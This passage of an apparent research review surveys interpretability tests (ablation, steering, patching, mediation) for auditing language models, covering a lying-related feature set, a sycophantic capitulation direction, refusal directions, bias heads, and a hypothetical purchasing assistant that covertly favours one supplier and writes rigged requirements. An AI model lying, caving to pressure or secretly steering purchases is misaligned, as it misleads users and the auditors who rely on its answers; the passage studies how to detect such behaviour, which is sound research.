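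Removing the 16 highest-ranked shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%, compared with 6% for probe-only features and 1% for random ones. The random features are a weaker control because most SAE features are zero on any given input, so removing a few at random removes almost nothing. The probe-only features are a better control, and the shared features' advantage over them shrank to 12.2% versus 8.5% when the researchers ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half.

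Removing the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect the model's output. Removing only 16 features flipped almost as many (17.6%) when they were chosen by how strongly each was active as well as how well it matched the probe. The probe therefore helps to find the features that the model uses, but its weights alone don't identify them reliably.

The flips lowered accuracy from 40% to 33%, so they were not a return to honesty. Out of 800 answers, 86 changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, which explains part of the imbalance, but 12% of "True" answers flipped, compared with 4% of "False" ones. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features carry evidence for "True", so removing them pushes every answer towards "False", whether or not that is correct. An auditor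 who saw only the false statements might have thought that the ablation had stopped the model from lying.

Every output remained a valid "True" or "False", so the flips weren't caused by the model breaking down. But one-word answers are an easy test of coherence, and the main result comes from one model, one layer and one SAE dictionary. The method also fails if the dictionary misses the probe's signal. For a probe that detects cheating in computer code, the SAE preserved only 26% of the signal, and removing the matching features left the probe's predictions almost unchanged.

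### A direction for giving in to pushback

Models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They asked trivia questions from a pool of 568, then objected plainly, by citing an authority, with distress, or by mentioning what other people think. They used five wordings for each type of objection. A "flip" is a reply that gives up a correct answer for a wrong one.

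To build the direction, they took questions on which a model had flipped under some objections and held firm under others, and averaged the difference between its activations in the two cases. Comparing replies to the same question stops the direction from simply separating easy questions from hard ones. Before collecting any data, they required the direction to reach an AUROC of 0.70 on questions left out of the fit and to beat directions fitted to shuffled labels. As a positive control, they ran the same procedure to detect whether the user had objected at all, and it scored 1.000 in every model. No direction met both requirements in the five models with 3 billion parameters or fewer, but all three larger models had one that did.

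They then removed the direction at every layer in three of the models:

| Model | AUROC | Gate | Flip rate before | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | Fail | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | Pass | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | Pass | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that a probe's quality, not its statistical significance, predicts whether its direction has a causal effect. The direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B did better than shuffled labels, but removing it had no clear effect. Three models are a small sample for such a rule. A fourth model, Qwen2.5-14B, passed the gate, but the budget ran out before the ablation.

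The smallest of the three models served as the negative control, to show that removing just any direction doesn't reduce flips. It is a weak control because its interval extends down to −5.9, so it can't rule out an effect as large as the one in Qwen2.5-7B. It is also a different model, so removing random directions from Qwen2.5-7B would have tested more directly whether the 4.8-point reduction is specific to this direction. Even taken at face value, that reduction leaves about three quarters of the flips in place.

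The direction may partly reflect the kind of objection. Each question got only one objection of each kind, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. In Qwen2.5-7B, 57% of the attention heads in the first layer passed their own significance thresholds, although heads that early can hardly reflect a decision to give in. The researchers checked this by fitting a separate direction for each kind of objection. These directions all pointed at least roughly the same way, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen2.5-7B, so the kind of objection is probably not the whole explanation.

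The study also measured five practical choices that can change a result of this size:

| Choice | What it changed |
|---|---|
| Numerical precision | Running the same model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed about one label in ten |
| Counting withdrawn answers as flips | In Qwen2.5-1.5B, emotional objections went from less to more disruptive than plain ones, though the reversed result was not significant |
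| Wording of the objection | Three wordings with no request to reconsider raised apparent withdrawals from 0.9% to between 25% and 30%, largely because models disputed the premise (for example, that they have friends) |
| Software for the intervention | Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetition in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% in the software for ordinary runs |
| Significance threshold for heads | A rule borrowed from the layer analysis rejected the best head in Qwen2.5-7B, which had passed a correction for testing all 784 heads |

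Aamir and Bin Adil used the same precision and software with and without the ablation, so differences in precision or software can't explain the 4.8-point change. In a comparison between two separate studies, such differences could easily be larger than the effect being measured.

### Other components can hide the effect

Ablation can also miss information that a model does use, because of the compensation by later components that researchers call self-repair.

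Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, found a possible case of self-repair while studying a direction linked to whether a model declines a spoken request. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the two kinds of request were almost perfectly separable, with an AUROC of at least 0.997, but removing the direction there lowered the model's tendency to decline by only 0.10 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 7.10 at layer 16. This could mean that layer 8 holds a copy the model doesn't use, or that later layers restored what the ablation removed. Removing each layer's direction from layer 8 through layer 15 together lowered the tendency by 6.01, which is consistent with restoration. However, layer 15 also has a large effect by itself, so the test doesn't settle which explanation is right.

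Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair comes from opposing components that are active all the time, not from backups that switch on when something breaks. They studied four models that judged statements true or false. In each, one or two neurons, which they call the core, carried 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Some later components opposed the core even in the untouched model. This opposition weakened when the researchers weakened the core's signal, and turned into support when they reversed the signal far enough. The verdict therefore changed less than the loss of the core would suggest.

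For a given later component, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = E_0 + \gamma\lambda$$

The dose $\lambda$ is 1 when the core has its normal value, 0 when it carries no information about true and false, and −1 when it has the value from the opposite statement. $E_0$ is what the component contributes at dose 0. A component with a negative slope $\gamma$ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may differ for other components and tasks, since the researchers picked components whose output related to words for truth or falsity and tested them on a single task.

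The dose axis also shows that ablation is less neutral than it sounds. Let $c$ be a core neuron's value on one statement, $c'$ its value on the opposite statement, and $m$ the average of the two. Setting the neuron to a value $z$ gives the dose

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - z)}{c' - c}$$

Suppose the neuron is at 4 for a true statement and 2 for its false counterpart. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes the difference. Setting it to 0, as many ablations do, gives the true statement a dose of −3, which takes it three times as far past neutral as swapping in the false statement's value would. The false statement gets a dose of +3, which strengthens its existing signal of falsehood. Zeroing this neuron would therefore push both verdicts towards "False". Tiwari and colleagues' ablations also set features to zero, and a feature that is active mainly on true statements would behave in the same way.

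Replacing an activation's value with its average over many inputs is a milder intervention. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that its strength still varies between pairs of statements, and is large when the two values in a pair are close together. Testing several strengths avoids relying on an arbitrary one.

### Strength and damage in steering

With steering, the researcher explicitly chooses the strength of the intervention, and it's tempting to increase it. In *Steerable by Design* (2026), doubling the strength of a difference-of-means direction in a Pythia model raised the score for the target concept from 0.50 to 0.82, but lowered a combined score for fluency and following instructions from 1.01 to 0.25. At ten times that strength, the concept score was higher still, although the output was no longer coherent language. The language model that graded the text was only detecting words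 related to the concept, so anyone relying on the concept score alone would have chosen the setting with the worst output.

Moderate steering can be much less destructive. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) describes steering models from English towards Chinese. At moderate strength, 98.0% of the reasoning switched to Chinese and final answers were still 80.5% accurate, though there were more formatting errors. Stronger steering could make the meaning drift or cause collapse.

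Standard benchmarks can miss the damage caused by steering. *Steering at the Source* (2026) steered models towards and away from various personas and found that their text could become incoherent before an instruction-following test detected a problem. Averages can also hide how much the effect varies between inputs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that the same steering direction has a strong effect on some inputs and no effect, or the opposite effect, on others.

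Researchers can limit the damage from steering by deciding in advance how much accuracy a model may lose. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, steered four models on seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, with limits of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of lost accuracy on three general benchmarks. For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer first, then the strength with the largest effect within the limit, then froze both and tested them on new data. With a limit of 1 point, only 37.5% of the settings still had the intended effect and stayed within the limit. This rose to 72.7% with 3 points and 76.8% with 5. Even settings that passed could harm abilities outside the three benchmarks. To make settings easier to compare across layers and models, whose activations differ greatly in length, Raj also reports each strength as a fraction of the typical activation's length.

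Removing a direction may change the scores a model gives to possible words without changing its response. When Foo and Lee removed their direction from four models, the scores for the first word shifted by a similar amount in each, but the share of responses that changed from declining to complying ranged from none to 75%.

### What random directions can and cannot rule out

If a large enough change in any direction produces the behaviour, the effect isn't specific to the chosen direction. Researchers test this with random directions of the same length, which can also have effects. In a storytelling experiment in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 7.8 percentage points at the highest strength. Compared with that random direction, the probe's direction raised the outcome by 33.9 points when added and lowered it by 24.9 points when subtracted.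 The experiment used only one random direction, so it doesn't show how much the effects of random directions vary.

Random directions are also a weak control, because most of them have little to do with anything the model computes. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared directions for a chosen task with structured directions of the same length. In Llama, the chosen direction had a normalised effect of 0.824, and none of the comparison directions exceeded 0.085. In Qwen, the chosen direction scored 0.544, which was higher than a random direction (0.175) but lower than three other structured directions (0.612 to 0.665). With only the random control, the researchers would have credited the effect to the task direction.

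Raj compared the real directions with random directions of equal length and with two harder controls: a direction fitted to shuffled labels, and one matched for how much it disturbed outputs that steering was not supposed to affect. The real directions did substantially better than all three.

### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can outperform every random control and still be misleading. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers patch only part of an activation from one input into another. That part may combine two directions, one that differs between the inputs but doesn't affect the output, and one that is normally dormant but can change the output. Patching then makes the model behave as if a feature had changed, but through a path the model doesn't otherwise use.

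*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem is broader, since neither direction has to be dormant or useless. The paper imagines a model in which one number in the activation records whether a sentence is about a man or a woman, and another determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". Suppose the gender number is −2 for "the man" and 2 for "the woman". The verb number is −1 for both, because both are singular, and the model writes "are" only when the verb number is positive.

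Patching from "the woman" into "the man" along the direction halfway between the two numbers' axes changes the activation from (−2, −1) to (0, 1), and the model writes "the man are". Replacing the whole activation gives (2, −1), and the model still writes "is", so gender doesn't control the verb. The partial patch wrongly suggests that it does, because it uses the difference in gender to change the number that controls the verb.

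The researchers found such links in real models by training the patch to produce the effect they wanted. In Pythia-1b, they could make the subject's gender control the verb. Their result for addition in Llama-3.1-8B was more worrying because the feature they looked for was plausible. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a 1, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. Patching a two-dimensional part of the activation from the second sum into the first could change the answer from 91 to 81, as a real "carry" feature would. But removing that part only reduced the model's arithmetic accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at 99.1%. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that self-repair could hide some dependence here. They also plotted how the output changed across those two dimensions and found that the direction separating the sums was at right angles to the one that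 changed the answer.

Researchers disagree about how much this undermines patching. Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues that a genuine representation can also lie partly in directions that don't affect the output, so a patch that uses them isn't automatically spurious. Sutter and colleagues answered that the problem is joining two causally unrelated directions, whichever ones they are. They give conditions they consider sufficient for two directions to be unrelated, but no general test.

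A steering direction can also act on the format of the answer rather than its meaning. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, built directions from questions about whether a behaviour was taboo (A), normal (B) or expected (C). They then reassigned the letters without changing the directions. Steering towards "expected" should favour whichever letter now stands for "expected" if it acts on the meaning, but should still favour C if it acts on the letter.

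With the original letters, steering shifted the model's preference by 4.63 on a logarithmic scale. When A stood for "expected", B for "taboo" and C for "normal", steering still raised the preference for the old letters by 3.00 and lowered the preference for the intended meanings by 0.33. The letter effect was larger than the meaning effect under all five reassignments. An intervention modelled on Li and colleagues' method, which shifts the attention heads that probes rate highest, also followed the letters more than the meanings in the three models that passed an initial check. On another dataset of social judgements, steering mostly followed the meaning, so the letter result doesn't hold for every task.

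Tests of truth directions often measure a preference for the word "True" over "False", so a direction that only promotes the word "True" could be mistaken for a truth direction. Asking the model to answer "False" for correct statements would reveal the mistake.

### Locating a fact and editing it

Researchers often confirm that they have located a behaviour by changing the model at that location and checking that the behaviour changes. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) showed that causal tests that located facts in a language model did not predict which layers were best to edit, and that edits elsewhere could work better. A successful edit alone therefore does not show that the edited location was necessary for the new behaviour, or that stronger evidence of localisation would have led to a better edit.

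The result needn't mean that the localisation was wrong. Layers add to a shared stream, so an edit in one layer can overwrite what another layer contributed. A developer who only wants to remove a behaviour may not need to know where it came from, but an auditor can't infer from a successful repair where the model stored the problem. Likewise, if ablating attention heads reduces social bias, that doesn't show that the bias was stored in those heads.

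### Controls for a sound test

Suppose an auditor has found a direction that seems to carry the purchasing assistant's preference for Norvik. If the model uses it for that purpose, removing it should let better bids win and stop the model from drafting requirements that only Norvik can meet. The model should still recommend Norvik when its bid is the best, and still know what the company sells. The auditor then has to rule out other explanations:

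| Control | How to apply it to the Norvik direction | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen settings | Choose the layer and strength on one set of tenders and test them on another | The result came from picking the best of many settings |
| Random directions | Use many, in the same model and layer, matched for how much they change the activations | Any disturbance of this size has the effect |
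| Structured directions | Use directions for other suppliers, and one fitted to shuffled labels | Any meaningful direction has the effect |
| Several doses, in both directions | Remove, reverse and strengthen the direction by degrees | The ablation overshot, or other components masked its effect |
| Fluency and other abilities | Read the model's full replies and test it on unrelated tasks | The model is generally damaged |
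| Changed answer format | Reorder the bids, relabel them, and ask for a written recommendation | The direction favours a letter, word or position |
| Whole-activation patch | Compare it with a patch along the direction alone | The partial patch created a link that the model lacks |

A null result also needs controls. The auditor should run the same procedure on a direction already known to affect the model's recommendations, such as one for price, to check that the test can detect an effect of the expected size. They should also remove the Norvik direction from several layers at once, in case later layers restore it. Foo and Lee used another check for ablations that do have an effect. For each prompt, they put back only the number they had removed, which undid 95% of the effect, while putting back a random direction's number undid none of it.

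## Locating social bias in layers and attention heads

Causal tests of social bias predate truth probes. In *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied what information a model uses, not just what it encodes. Causal mediation analysis splits the effect of a change into the part that passes through a chosen component and the part that bypasses it.

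### Direct and indirect effects

Suppose a model reads "The nurse said that" and prefers "she" to "he" as the next word, but prefers "he" when a researcher changes "nurse" to "man". How much of that change passes through one attention head?

Write $x$ for the original prompt, $x'$ for the edited one and $z(x)$ for the head's output on $x$. Let $y(x, z)$ be the model's preference for "she" when it reads $x$ while the researcher holds the head's output at $z$. Then

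$$\text{Total effect} = y(x', z(x')) - y(x, z(x))$$

$$\text{Direct effect} = y(x', z(x)) - y(x, z(x))$$

$$\text{Indirect effect} = y(x, z(x')) - y(x, z(x))$$

Here are invented values for the preference, on a logarithmic scale:

| Prompt | Head's output taken from | Preference for "she" | Difference from the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Nurse | 2.0 | |
| Man | Man | −3.0 | −5.0 (total) |
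| Man | Nurse | −2.4 | −4.4 (direct) |
| Nurse | Man | 1.2 | −0.8 (indirect) |

Measuring the indirect effect means patching the head's activation. The direct and indirect effects (which sum to −5.2 here) need not add up to the total effect, because the head's influence can depend on the rest of the prompt.

Vig and colleagues used this approach to identify neurons and attention heads in GPT-2 that contribute to gender bias. But a head can have a large indirect effect without encoding a stereotype. A head that passes on the subject's gender would affect the pronoun both when the subject is "man", which is male by definition, and when it is "nurse", which is only stereotypically female. Most later attempts to locate bias face some version of this problem.

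### Gendered language in early layers

A model can also respond differently to users depending on how they write. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style used more hedges, tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" and warm adjectives, all of which linguists have found more often in women's language, while the other avoided them. Four models tended to answer the first style in simpler language, most clearly in emails and job applications. Prompt complexity explained at most 34% of the variation in reply complexity, so the models were not simply matching the complexity of the prompt.

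To find where this happens, Van Koevering and Field trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to tell the two styles apart. Accuracy rose from chance at the token embeddings to 96.2% after one layer, peaked at 98.8% at layer 5 and stayed above 96% through the last layer. They then patched activations from one version of a prompt into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the model's word predictions changed. Patching layers 0 to 7 changed the predictions most, and these early layers are also where probe accuracy rose and peaked.

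The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The shift was 6.57 at the strongest layer and still 5.44 at layer 22, a decline of only 17%. Early layers also tend to produce larger shifts because replacing the activations there comes close to giving the model the other prompt. And the measure counts any change in the predictions, including changes unrelated to how simple the reply is. The experiment locates the difference in writing style better than it locates the bias. Steering has the same limitation, because adding the layer-5 probe direction made the model hedge more, which shows control over style. The output also stayed coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths.

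The researchers also told models to sign off with a typically male or female name. The name did not significantly affect the complexity of the replies, although a probe could identify the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, again performing best at layer 5. This looks like information that a model represents but does not use. However, the behavioural results come mainly from GPT-4, while the probing results come from Llama.

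### "Us" and "them" in the connections between components

In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. They gave four models prompts about 165 identities, such as "Consider yourself liberals. We are so", and compared these prompts with versions that used "They". Their bias score is the probability of happy next words minus the probability of unhappy ones. They ranked the edges by estimating how much this score would change if an edge carried its value from a prompt in which "abc" replaced the identity.

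The highest-ranked edges were mostly in the middle and late layers. Prama and colleagues then patched the top 1% of edges and compared the result with that of patching the same number of random edges.

| Model | Layers with most of the top edges | Fall in bias score: top edges / random | Fall in HellaSwag score: top edges / random |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | 8–9 | 3.2% / 1.6% | 7.0% / 5.5% |
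| GPT-2 Large (36 layers) | Around 25 | 14.8% / 5.7% | 23.7% / 29.0% |
| Llama-2 7B (32 layers) | Around 20 | 26.4% / 6.3% | 64.2% / 65.6% |
| Llama-3 8B (32 layers) | 14–23 and 28–31 | 35.6% / 9.9% | 54.0% / 50.4% |

Patching the top-ranked edges hurt HellaSwag performance about as much as patching random edges, but it lowered the bias score two to four times as much. The top-ranked edges therefore seem to matter more for this bias, but they don't form a separate bias circuit, since patching them also severely damaged the models' general language ability.

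Other evidence for a compact circuit is weaker. Removing the top 5% of edges cut a summary score by at least 90% in most cases, but that score came from the same estimates that ranked the edges. A more independent test kept only the top 30 edges and removed the rest. The bias score then differed from the full model's by 61% to 86%, so 30 edges leave most of the behaviour unexplained.

### Whether the location survives training

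Prama and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on the works of Shakespeare, which have no obvious connection with the identities in the prompts. Of the 300 top edges for positive statements about "us", 92% stayed in the top 300 in GPT-2 Small, but only 2% did in Llama-2 7B. A list of biased edges could therefore become outdated after a model is fine-tuned on unrelated text.

Coarser maps of bias look more stable. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. In OLMo 2 1B, the preference for stereotypes rose most sharply in the first 7% of pre-training, at about the same time as general language ability. The preference then changed little, even during the later training that turns the model into an assistant.

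Yahia and colleagues traced the preference in pairs such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent". They added noise to the word "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype, and restored the clean activation at one layer and token. Their normalised indirect effect is the share of the lost preference that returns:

$$\text{NIE} = \frac{\text{restored} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

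If the preference is 0.30 in the clean run, 0.10 after the noise and 0.25 after the restoration, the restoration recovers three quarters of the lost preference, so the NIE is 0.75. In three model families, the curves of NIE across layers were very similar before and after assistant training. Restoring activations from the base model worked about as well in the assistant as restoring the assistant's own, and vice versa. The tracing used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Noise on "Italy" also removes all the other information the model has about the word, so an activation that restores the preference may only be restoring the subject of the sentence.

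The two studies can both be right, because a behaviour can stay in the same layers while its individual connections change. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) reports this pattern for anchoring, a different kind of bias in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama handled the anchor in much the same layers, but small circuits transferred less reliably between the versions. Circuits made of edges also reproduced the effect better than circuits made of whole heads and MLPs. If the same holds for social bias, an individual head may be the wrong unit to search for.

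### Political perspective as a direction

Bias may also lie along a direction in activation space instead of in particular components. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found approximately linear directions that correspond to political perspective. *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to build such directions from paired left-wing and right-wing statements. One of its techniques takes the main axis of variation in the differences between paired activations, and another trains a linear probe.

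A model needs to distinguish left from right to summarise a debate fairly, so having a political direction does not by itself make it biased. The bias would be a tendency to favour one side when nobody has asked for a political view. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 24 models in which most conversational models leaned left of centre, although users could steer them to any part of the spectrum. To locate this lean, a researcher would have to start from neutral questions and find what moves the model off-centre, because contrasting left-wing and right-wing statements finds only the direction that separates them.

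### An audit of bias heads

Han and colleagues (2026) designed a method called DiffHeads to find the attention heads behind unfair answers and remove their contribution. In *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, Alam (2026) tested this kind of method on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The models were given a persona and asked to choose between two groups, as in "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women?" One prompt asked for a direct answer and another for step-by-step reasoning. An answer counted as unfair if it picked a group and fair if it declined or hedged. Qwen's answers were unfair 80% of the time when it answered directly and 22.5% of the time when it reasoned step by step. For Llama, the figures were 77.8% and 16.7%. Both models were unfair far less often when they reasoned first, which confirms the difference in behaviour that DiffHeads starts from.

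Each head then gets one score on the unfair answers and another on the fair ones:

$$S_h = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{r \in R}\Big[\big(W_h\, z_{r,h}\big)^\top \bar{v}\Big]_+^2$$

Here $R$ is the set of response tokens, $z_{r,h}$ is the head's output at token $r$, and $W_h$ maps that output into the residual stream. The reference direction $\bar{v}$ comes from the response's own activations, and the brackets turn negative values into zero. A head scores highly if it pushes strongly along $\bar{v}$. Alam selected the heads that ranked in the top 20 for unfair answers but not for fair ones, which gave ten heads in each model.

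#### The explanation that failed

Alam built a second map from the same scores, contrasting long answers with short ones regardless of fairness. It was nearly the reverse of the first, with a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, because a model can pick a group in a few words, while declining usually takes longer. Qwen's unfair answers averaged 34.5 tokens and its fair ones 104.8. Further checks, including one that scored only the first 12 tokens of every answer, also suggested that the "bias heads" simply responded to short answers.

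All these checks used data in which the short answers were mostly the unfair ones. To separate the two properties, Alam added a prompt that asked for a choice with a detailed explanation, and another that asked for one short sentence. These produced the missing combinations, long unfair answers and short fair ones. Alam kept the ten selected Qwen heads fixed and compared their score with length and with the label under each prompt:

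| Prompt | Labelled answers | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with the unfair label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | +0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 40 | +0.224 | +0.615 |
| Detailed explanation | 60 | −0.277 | +0.387 |
| One short sentence | 60 | −0.025 | +0.725 |

Reply length alone doesn't explain the score. If it did, the two would have a strong negative correlation under every prompt, but with the one-sentence prompt, where replies averaged ten tokens, length explained 1% of the variation in the score. That figure alone proves little, since the lengths hardly varied. But the score still separated unfair answers from fair ones, so something other than length must have produced the difference. Pooling all four prompts gives a correlation of −0.758, mainly because length and score both differ between prompts.

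The prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score across all the answers, compared with 52% for length and the fairness label combined. Scores tended to be high for the one-sentence and step-by-step prompts, which gave the shortest and longest replies, and low for detailed explanations, which were intermediate in length. A steady trend with length can't explain this pattern. The four prompts differ in wording, format and the position of the instruction, so the experiment does not show which of these the heads respond to.

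#### Bias or the name of a group

Length was rejected as the explanation for the score's strong correlation with the fairness label, but the heads could still be responding either to fairness or to whether an answer names a group. An answer such as "Men" is unfair and names a group, while "That isn't determined by gender" is fair and names no group. Under the one-sentence prompt, the fairness label and the presence of a group's name agreed on 59 of 60 answers. The label and length together explained 55.0% of the variation in the score, and the presence of a group's name and length together explained 53.4%.

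The aliasing problem from Jayabahu's ally trials also appears here. Part of it comes from the labelling rule, which counts an answer as unfair only if it names a group. To separate unfairness from naming a group, a researcher could require every answer to mention both groups, or compare the probabilities of fixed answers instead of having the model write freely. Alam measured the overlap only for the one-sentence prompt, and longer refusals may name the groups more often.

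#### Removing the heads, and the opposite heads

Han and colleagues don't specify which layer the reference direction should come from, so Alam tried two versions, which selected largely different heads. Alam then removed the selected heads while the models answered 80 new questions.

| Model | Layer of the reference direction | Change in unfairness rate | Answers that became fair / unfair | Unclassifiable answers |
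|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Final layer | +1.3 points | 1 / 2 | 0 |
| Qwen | Same layer as the head | +11.1 points | 0 / 8 | 1 |
| Llama | Same layer as the head | +8.6 points | 3 / 11 | 7 |
| Llama | Final layer | −12.7 points | Excluded | 25 |

Leaving aside the last row, removing the heads never made the models fairer. But in one early run, the code for removing the heads had silently stopped working, and the results looked just like a real null result.

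As a positive control, Alam removed the opposite set of heads, those that ranked in the top 20 for fair answers but not for unfair ones. In the main version of this test, 8 of Qwen's 19 fair answers became unfair, as did 13 of Llama's, and no unfair answers became fair. Almost all the fair answers were refusals to choose, so removing these heads had turned refusals into unfair answers. Alam used the same scoring formula, code and questions as before, so the procedure could detect changes of this size.

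The control showed that the experiment can detect a rise in unfairness, but the method is meant to reduce it. Random sets of heads partly fill this gap, because some of them made several answers fair and the experiment registered those changes. But they also weaken any claim that refusal is located in the opposite set, since one random set in Qwen eliminated all 19 refusals. Across the usable random sets, Qwen's unfairness rate ranged from 64.1% to 100%, so the result of comparing a chosen set with a single random one could depend heavily on which random set was used.

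#### How broken output can look fair

The method's apparent success in the last row of the table is doubtful because 25 of Llama's 80 answers (31%) had become unclassifiable, above Alam's limit of 20%. Of the other 55, 32 (58.2%) were unfair. Counting the unclassifiable answers as "not unfair" would have lowered the rate to 40% and made the damage look like even better debiasing.

Garbled text can also be mistaken for a refusal. On an earlier set of questions, removing one random set of heads turned 19 of Qwen's answers from unfair to fair. Fourteen of those answers contained faults such as doubled words ("the the"), and the improvement disappeared once Alam dropped all the faulty answers. Someone who looked only at the fairness score might deploy a damaged model, believing it was fairer.

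The audit used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and ran compressed versions of both models. It leaves open whether attention heads carry social bias. Removing the persona from the prompt lowered Qwen's unfairness rate from 96.7% to 18.0% on one set of questions, so such a method may map how a model follows an instruction to be opinionated more than a bias it has by default.

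### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) had much more success with directions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they had models decide whether to interview job applicants, using real résumés in which only the name changed. Every prompt also told the model not to discriminate. With a simple task description, this instruction kept the difference in interview rates between groups below 2 percentage points. When the researchers added details about a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared. The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men in every model that showed one.

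The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks computed directions for race and gender from a separate set of artificial examples. At every layer and token, they moved the activation to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. In four open models, this always brought the gaps below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. The method also worked when the résumé gave no name and only membership of a college's alumni network hinted at race, which is good evidence that the race direction captures more than names.

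Broken output probably doesn't explain the results, since average interview rates in the unbiased settings changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 0.5 in Gemma-2 27B, but by 3.7 in Gemma-3 12B. Setting the position along each direction to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

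This success may not carry over to other methods and models. Karvonen and Marks cite Nguyen and Tan (2025), who erased race information from two smaller models. This reduced bias by only about half and generalised poorly to new prompts.

### Whether a successful fix shows where the bias is

As the research on editing facts showed, a fix can work without showing where the model stored the problem. The hiring edit removes much of the information about the applicant's group, so the model has less of it to use in its decision. The mechanism that turns that information into a different decision could remain in the model, unchanged but inactive.

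Karvonen and Marks edited every layer and every token, which makes sense if the aim is to leave no copy of the information behind. But an experiment that edits everywhere can't provide evidence for one location over another. It does support the narrower claim that the models' unequal decisions depended on something along the race and gender directions. Comparing these with random directions edited in the same way would strengthen that claim.

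To locate the bias, a researcher could apply the edit to a few layers at a time and see where it first closes the gap. If the edit works only before layer 20, for example, the information has probably already influenced the decision by then. The researcher could then look for the components that read the direction by patching them between the simple and realistic prompts, since the models represent race in both but discriminate mainly in the realistic ones.

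### Side effects on other biases

Reducing one bias in a model may make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) ran 160 experiments, applying four debiasing methods to ten models. Each experiment targeted one bias (race, religion, gender or profession), and the researchers then tested the model for all four.

Their main measure combines coherence with fairness. Let LMS be the percentage of examples in which the model prefers a meaningful continuation to an unrelated one, and SS the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to its opposite. The combined score is

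$$\text{ICAT} = \text{LMS} \times \frac{\min(\text{SS},\, 100 - \text{SS})}{50}$$

A model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 60 scores 72. If debiasing lowers its SS to 55 and its LMS to 75, its score falls to 67.5, even though it prefers stereotypes less often. The score includes the LMS because a model that guessed at random would have a perfect SS of 50.

Only 20.6% of the experiments significantly improved the combined score for the bias they targeted. The score became significantly worse in 31.5% of tests on the other biases. Chand and colleagues attribute this to entanglement. Texts about religion, for instance, often also discuss ethnicity and gender roles, so a model may represent these subjects in overlapping ways, and changing one disturbs the others.

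Crude interventions could explain part of the harm. Two of the methods computed a bias direction from final-layer activations and then removed it from one or more of the last layers, although the same concept may correspond to a different direction in each layer. Removing it from the second-to-last layer reduced the preference for stereotypes in only 35% of the targeted tests, while a method that edited the model's weights did so in 72.5%. A lower combined score can also reflect lost coherence instead of more bias. The test for religion had only 78 examples, so the large swings in its scores may be partly noise.

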